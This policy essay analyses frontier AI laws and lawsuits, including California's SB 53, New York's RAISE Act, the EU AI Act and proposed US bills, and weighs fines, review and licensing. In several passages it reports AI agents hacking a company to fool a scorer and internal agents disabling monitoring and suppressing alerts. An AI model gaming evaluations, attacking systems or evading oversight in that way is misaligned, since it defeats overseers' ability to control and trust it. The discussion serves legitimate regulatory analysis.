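California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates, is a "large" one and has extra duties. The text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), contains three main disclosure rules:

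- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model no later than the day it releases it. A model card will do, but a large developer's must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
- A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it picks itself.
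- Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

If SB 53 had been in force when Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company would have had to publish the model card by launch day instead of late. The Deep Think dispute arose after the law took effect, but it is harder to settle. Google had to publish a report in February if the update was a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but under SB 53 each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides that.

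The rule on incidents is narrow. Harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. Theft of the weights or loss of control counts if it injures or kills someone. No injuries have been reported from the Hugging Face break-in. That leaves one category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether agents that hacked a company to fool a scorer fit that description.

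A later discovery fits it better. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Even if OpenAI reported this to the state, the public might not know, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

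New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It copies most of California's definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have reasonable grounds to believe one has occurred. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' attack on 20 July and announced it the next day, so even New York's deadline would not have led to an earlier announcement.

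### A duty to keep one's own rules

Both states require large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. This makes a company's promises legally binding, although the company still chooses what to promise.

If SB 53 had applied in August 2025, California could have sought a fine from xAI for releasing Grok Code Fast 1 when it exceeded the company's own limit on lying. The state would have had to show that the model was big enough to count as a frontier model and that the limit was part of the framework the law requires. The law was in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it, which OpenAI denied. A court could have decided whether the wording of OpenAI's framework was ambiguous, but only the Attorney General can bring such a case, and customers would have had the model long before any judgment.

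A company under this duty can still weaken its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic could have lawfully dropped its pause commitment even if it had put the commitment in its legal framework, because it explained the change on the day the change took effect.

New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement text on the New York State Senate's website has no such ban. A developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it fully can release a dangerous model without breaking either state's law.

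### What the fines amount to

Gallagher compared SB 53's cap on fines, $1 million per violation, with Anthropic's annual revenue rate at the time. At nearly $20 billion a year, the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. By the end of July 2026 the rate had passed $65 billion, or roughly $124,000 a minute, so the largest fine now equals about eight minutes of revenue. For OpenAI, at its second-quarter revenue, it equals about 20 minutes.

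New York originally set its maximum penalty at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| Penalty | Maximum | Equivalent in Anthropic's sales at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
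| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| RAISE Act before the amendment, each later violation | $30 million | 4 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 11 days, if sales were the same the year before |

Suppose skipping six weeks of safety work earned a company an extra $750 million in sales, the rough figure used earlier for Anthropic's delay. A $1 million fine would not change the decision, even if the company were certain to pay it. A European fine of 3% of $65 billion, or $1.95 billion, would cancel the expected gain if the company had more than about a 38% chance of paying it in full. But the European maximum depends on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic took in only $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, so a fine imposed in 2026 would be far smaller.

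A violation can also bring bad publicity and an investigation, both of which may worry a company more than the fine. But lawmakers who wanted the fine itself to deter companies would have tied it to revenue, as the EU did.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

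A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They must normally report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to show in some other way that it does.

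Of the public bodies described here outside China, the Commission comes closest to being able to stop a release. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it. If it finds serious evidence of systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. It gained these powers only on 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to show much about how firmly it will use them. It does not approve models in advance, and its authority over models that a company uses only internally, in another country, is doubtful.

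### Review before release

A review can give officials information or the power to veto a release. Under the US government's voluntary system, created by Executive Order 14409, developers may submit frontier models before release. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Warner, reports that Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats complained in August that the system's standards for judging national security risk were opaque and its oversight unpredictable. Unpredictable reviews are bad for both safety and business because engineers cannot prepare for a test whose standard they don't know.

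Warner wants to make review compulsory. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat.

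Such a rule would have given the board access to GPT-6.2 Astra by early October at the latest. The board could have learned before the November release that the model could break into a hardened network without help, which the British institute reported on 1 December. The rule would have done much less about the Hugging Face attack, because one of the models involved was an internal research model with no planned release from which to count back a deadline.

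Another Warner bill, S.5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. Anthropic currently makes that much in sales every 49 seconds, so the minimum would have to be much higher to matter. Giving the agency the weights would also create another place where spies could steal them.

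### Licensing

Under medicines licensing, a company must prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and if the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market. In the United States, a company may release an AI model unless someone finds a reason to stop it, so when the evidence is unclear, the release can go ahead.

New York's law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement contains names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the law does not require officials to judge the model. According to Morrison Foerster, a developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees.

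China comes closer to licensing. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion have had to assess its security and register it with the authorities, who can prevent its release. The authorities focus heavily on political content, so a model can pass without anyone establishing that it is safe in the sense used by Western safety frameworks.

In September, American senators were negotiating a bill with a similar power over catastrophic risks. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A licensing authority would have had to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a Critical cyber rating. The authority might well have approved the release, but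 the public could then have held someone other than OpenAI responsible for the decision.

Licensing also carries the greatest risk of error. Officials may become too cautious, because they would be blamed for approving a dangerous model, while few people would notice the benefits lost when they wrongly blocked one. A government could also use the power to punish a company it dislikes, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in February makes that concern credible.

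### Congress before and after the elections

Warner's request needed the consent of every senator, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and warned against legislating hastily during a race with China, according to Roll Call.

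Cruz's concern about unchecked officials is reasonable, and lawmakers could address it by letting a company appeal quickly to a court. But a judge needs a written standard to apply, and Cruz's objection leaves open who would write it. Cruz said he was still working on a catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On the same day, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

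The House had its own draft from June, the Great American AI Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws for three years, and quotes a safety group's complaint that it does too little about advanced AI. The Office of Representative Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) defines acceptable risk partly by a model's anticipated benefits. That makes sense in principle, but the developer will usually have the most optimistic estimate of those benefits. ArcaMax reported that the technology trade group NetChoice broadly supported the effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted mandatory testing before deployment and promised a bill on liability.

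The dispute over state laws has run alongside these bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal SB 53, which remains valid unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down, but it threatens the federal funds of states with such laws. Democratic senators proposed the GUARDRAILS Act to cancel the order, according to Maui Now.

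A single national rule would be easier for companies to follow, and a model that escapes control would not be confined to one state. But Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding the state laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. Companies would then have a single set of rules that barely covered catastrophic risk.

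*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, by Smith (2026), predicts that the Democrats' gains in the November midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Warner would have to start again in January, when the new Congress begins. Trump can veto any bill it passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. Tougher oversight is more likely than a new law, because congressional committees can demand documents and testimony without the president's signature. They could obtain the internal messages that would show whether executives put release dates ahead of safety.

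Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators behind the laws in California, New York and Illinois, do not seem to think their laws are enough. After the Hugging Face attack, they called on the companies to agree among themselves to slow down, with independent verification (Office of Senator Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

### California against OpenAI

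On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls over the break-in. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists two legal grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Both are much older than SB 53 and may be much stronger in this case.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud under it, the state must show that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to deceive the public. It does not have to show that OpenAI meant to lie or that anyone lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The omission would be misleading only if OpenAI gave people reason to think there were no other incidents,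 or if the omitted incidents contradicted something it had said.

The law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $200,000 each. If it counted a million Californians who read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion each. In an earlier case over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, California courts counted individual brochures and other communications, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $1,250 for each one, or about $302 million in total.

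To prove public nuisance, the state has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Courts have disagreed about how broadly this old doctrine applies. Californian cities and counties used it to win a judgment against lead paint makers, who later settled for $305 million, while Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. Bonta's claim is harder in one respect, because the danger to critical infrastructure that he describes has not yet led to disaster.

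OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has found. That argument may help against the nuisance claim, where a court will ask what a reasonable developer would have done, but it is a weak answer to the claim that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on what the company itself said.

Besides money, Bonta is asking for court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and surrender the profits from them. A judge who granted those orders could require isolated test environments or constant monitoring, and could punish OpenAI for disobeying. The San Francisco court would then have more say over how OpenAI tests its models than any regulator has, and the judge would have to learn about AI testing during the case.

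Even if the suit is justified, it may lead other companies to investigate less or publish less, because Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own reports about agents disabling their monitoring and models becoming harder to supervise. Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting honest incident reports from use as evidence, as aviation authorities partly do, while keeping penalties for hiding incidents.

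### The other lawsuits

Florida has asked for a halt to new models. A court normally orders a halt before trial only if the state shows that it is likely to win, that waiting would cause harm money cannot repair, and that the order serves the public interest. This would be difficult to prove about a model that does not exist yet. A narrower request, such as stopping one kind of test until the company fixes its monitoring, would have a better chance.

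The people bringing a class action over the break-in must show that they suffered an actual injury, that OpenAI's carelessness caused it and that their claims are similar enough to try together. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face said five customer datasets were accessed. The owners of those datasets may have a claim, but users who only worried about their data will probably struggle.

In the wrongful-death cases, the harm is clear and the dispute is about its cause. The Raine family must show that ChatGPT was defective or OpenAI was negligent, and that the defect or negligence contributed substantially to their son's death. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. In a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida allowed the claims to proceed in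 May 2025 and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided who was to blame.

The Raines' complaint also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to launch before Google. The Washington Post had reported in 2024 that employees felt pressed to finish the tests in a week, while OpenAI said it had not cut corners. The family's lawyers can demand the internal documents and question the people involved under oath, which journalists and groups that publish scorecards cannot do.

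Lawsuits are therefore good at exposing how a company made a decision, and they deter harms that fall on identifiable people soon after release. OpenAI announced parental controls within days of the Raines' suit, although the publicity alone might have prompted the announcement. Lawsuits are a weak deterrent against a rare catastrophe, because no company could pay the damages.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a partial remedy. When a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The Hugging Face break-in would be a natural candidate for such damages, since the same agents might have attacked a hospital. A court would have to estimate how likely that was, and two honest experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand.

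### What companies ask for and what they pay for

Company leaders have called more loudly for regulation as their models have improved. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes their increasingly urgent warnings and the political resistance they have met in Washington. Their record on bills is mixed. California's SB 1047 is a useful test because it would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and exposed them to larger penalties than SB 53 does. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

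| Company | Support for binding rules | Opposition and election spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53; said the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs | Gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards |
| OpenAI | Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023; signed the EU code | Opposed SB 1047 and SB 53; its president, Greg Brockman, is a leading donor to Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws |
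| Google | Signed the EU code | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Meta | Signed September's voluntary accord | Opposed SB 1047; refused the EU code; committed about $65 million to groups active in state elections |
| xAI | Musk supported SB 1047; signed the EU code's safety chapter | Sued California in December 2025 over a law on disclosing training data |

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first target was Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money, so his donations do not prove what the company wants, but legislators are unlikely to ignore that he helps fund a campaign against them. Meta spent about $26 million on ordinary federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each.

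Anthropic's spending matches its public position better than any other company's, which is some evidence of sincerity, though the rules it supports might also hurt its competitors more than Anthropic. OpenAI's record is the hardest to reconcile with its public position, because it asked for a licensing agency and then opposed two bills that were weaker than licensing. It argued in 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead of the states. That argument would be more persuasive if Brockman were funding candidates who wanted a strict federal law.

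Companies can oppose a bill through trade groups without using their own names. An analysis by the California Assembly lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters and the Chamber of Progress among its opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it.

### The case against binding rules

Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects that the technology moves faster than legislators. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations illustrates the problem. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so the threshold may one day exclude a dangerous model and include a harmless one. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

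The Office of Senator Warner (2026) has published what appears to be the text of S.5061, which takes another approach. It defines a model as frontier if the model performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, whatever its size. This definition stays current longer than one based on a count of operations, but a company can more easily dispute whether it applies. Ball's objection is a good reason to let an expert agency update technical rules, but a weaker reason to have no rules, since a duty to tell the truth about test results does not go out of date.

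The cost to small firms is a more serious problem for licensing than for the laws now in force. Under SB 53, only large developers have to write a framework, and only they can be fined. The exemption may be too generous, because a laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue yet would count as small, however powerful its model. An earlier version of New York's law would have avoided this by defining large developers by computing instead of revenue.

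Some critics expect the biggest companies to capture the regulators. Large firms can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and they employ many of the people an agency would want to hire. A licensing board that relied on advice from Anthropic and OpenAI might write their existing practices into law and shut out a rival with a better method. This risk is the best argument for starting with disclosure and incident reports, which cost a newcomer little. But companies already write their own rules, so an agency would have to be thoroughly captured before it gave them more control than they have now.

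Competition with China is a stronger argument against rules that slow research than against review before release. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, but a 45-day review would do little to help a Chinese laboratory catch up, because the developer can go on training its next model while officials examine the finished one. Some of the review would also overlap with the company's own tests. The main loss would be 45 days of sales, which would hurt the company. Because training can continue, review before release also does little to slow a dangerous race inside the companies. A rule that slowed that race would have to cover training and internal use, and competition with China is a strong objection to such a rule unless China accepts a similar one.
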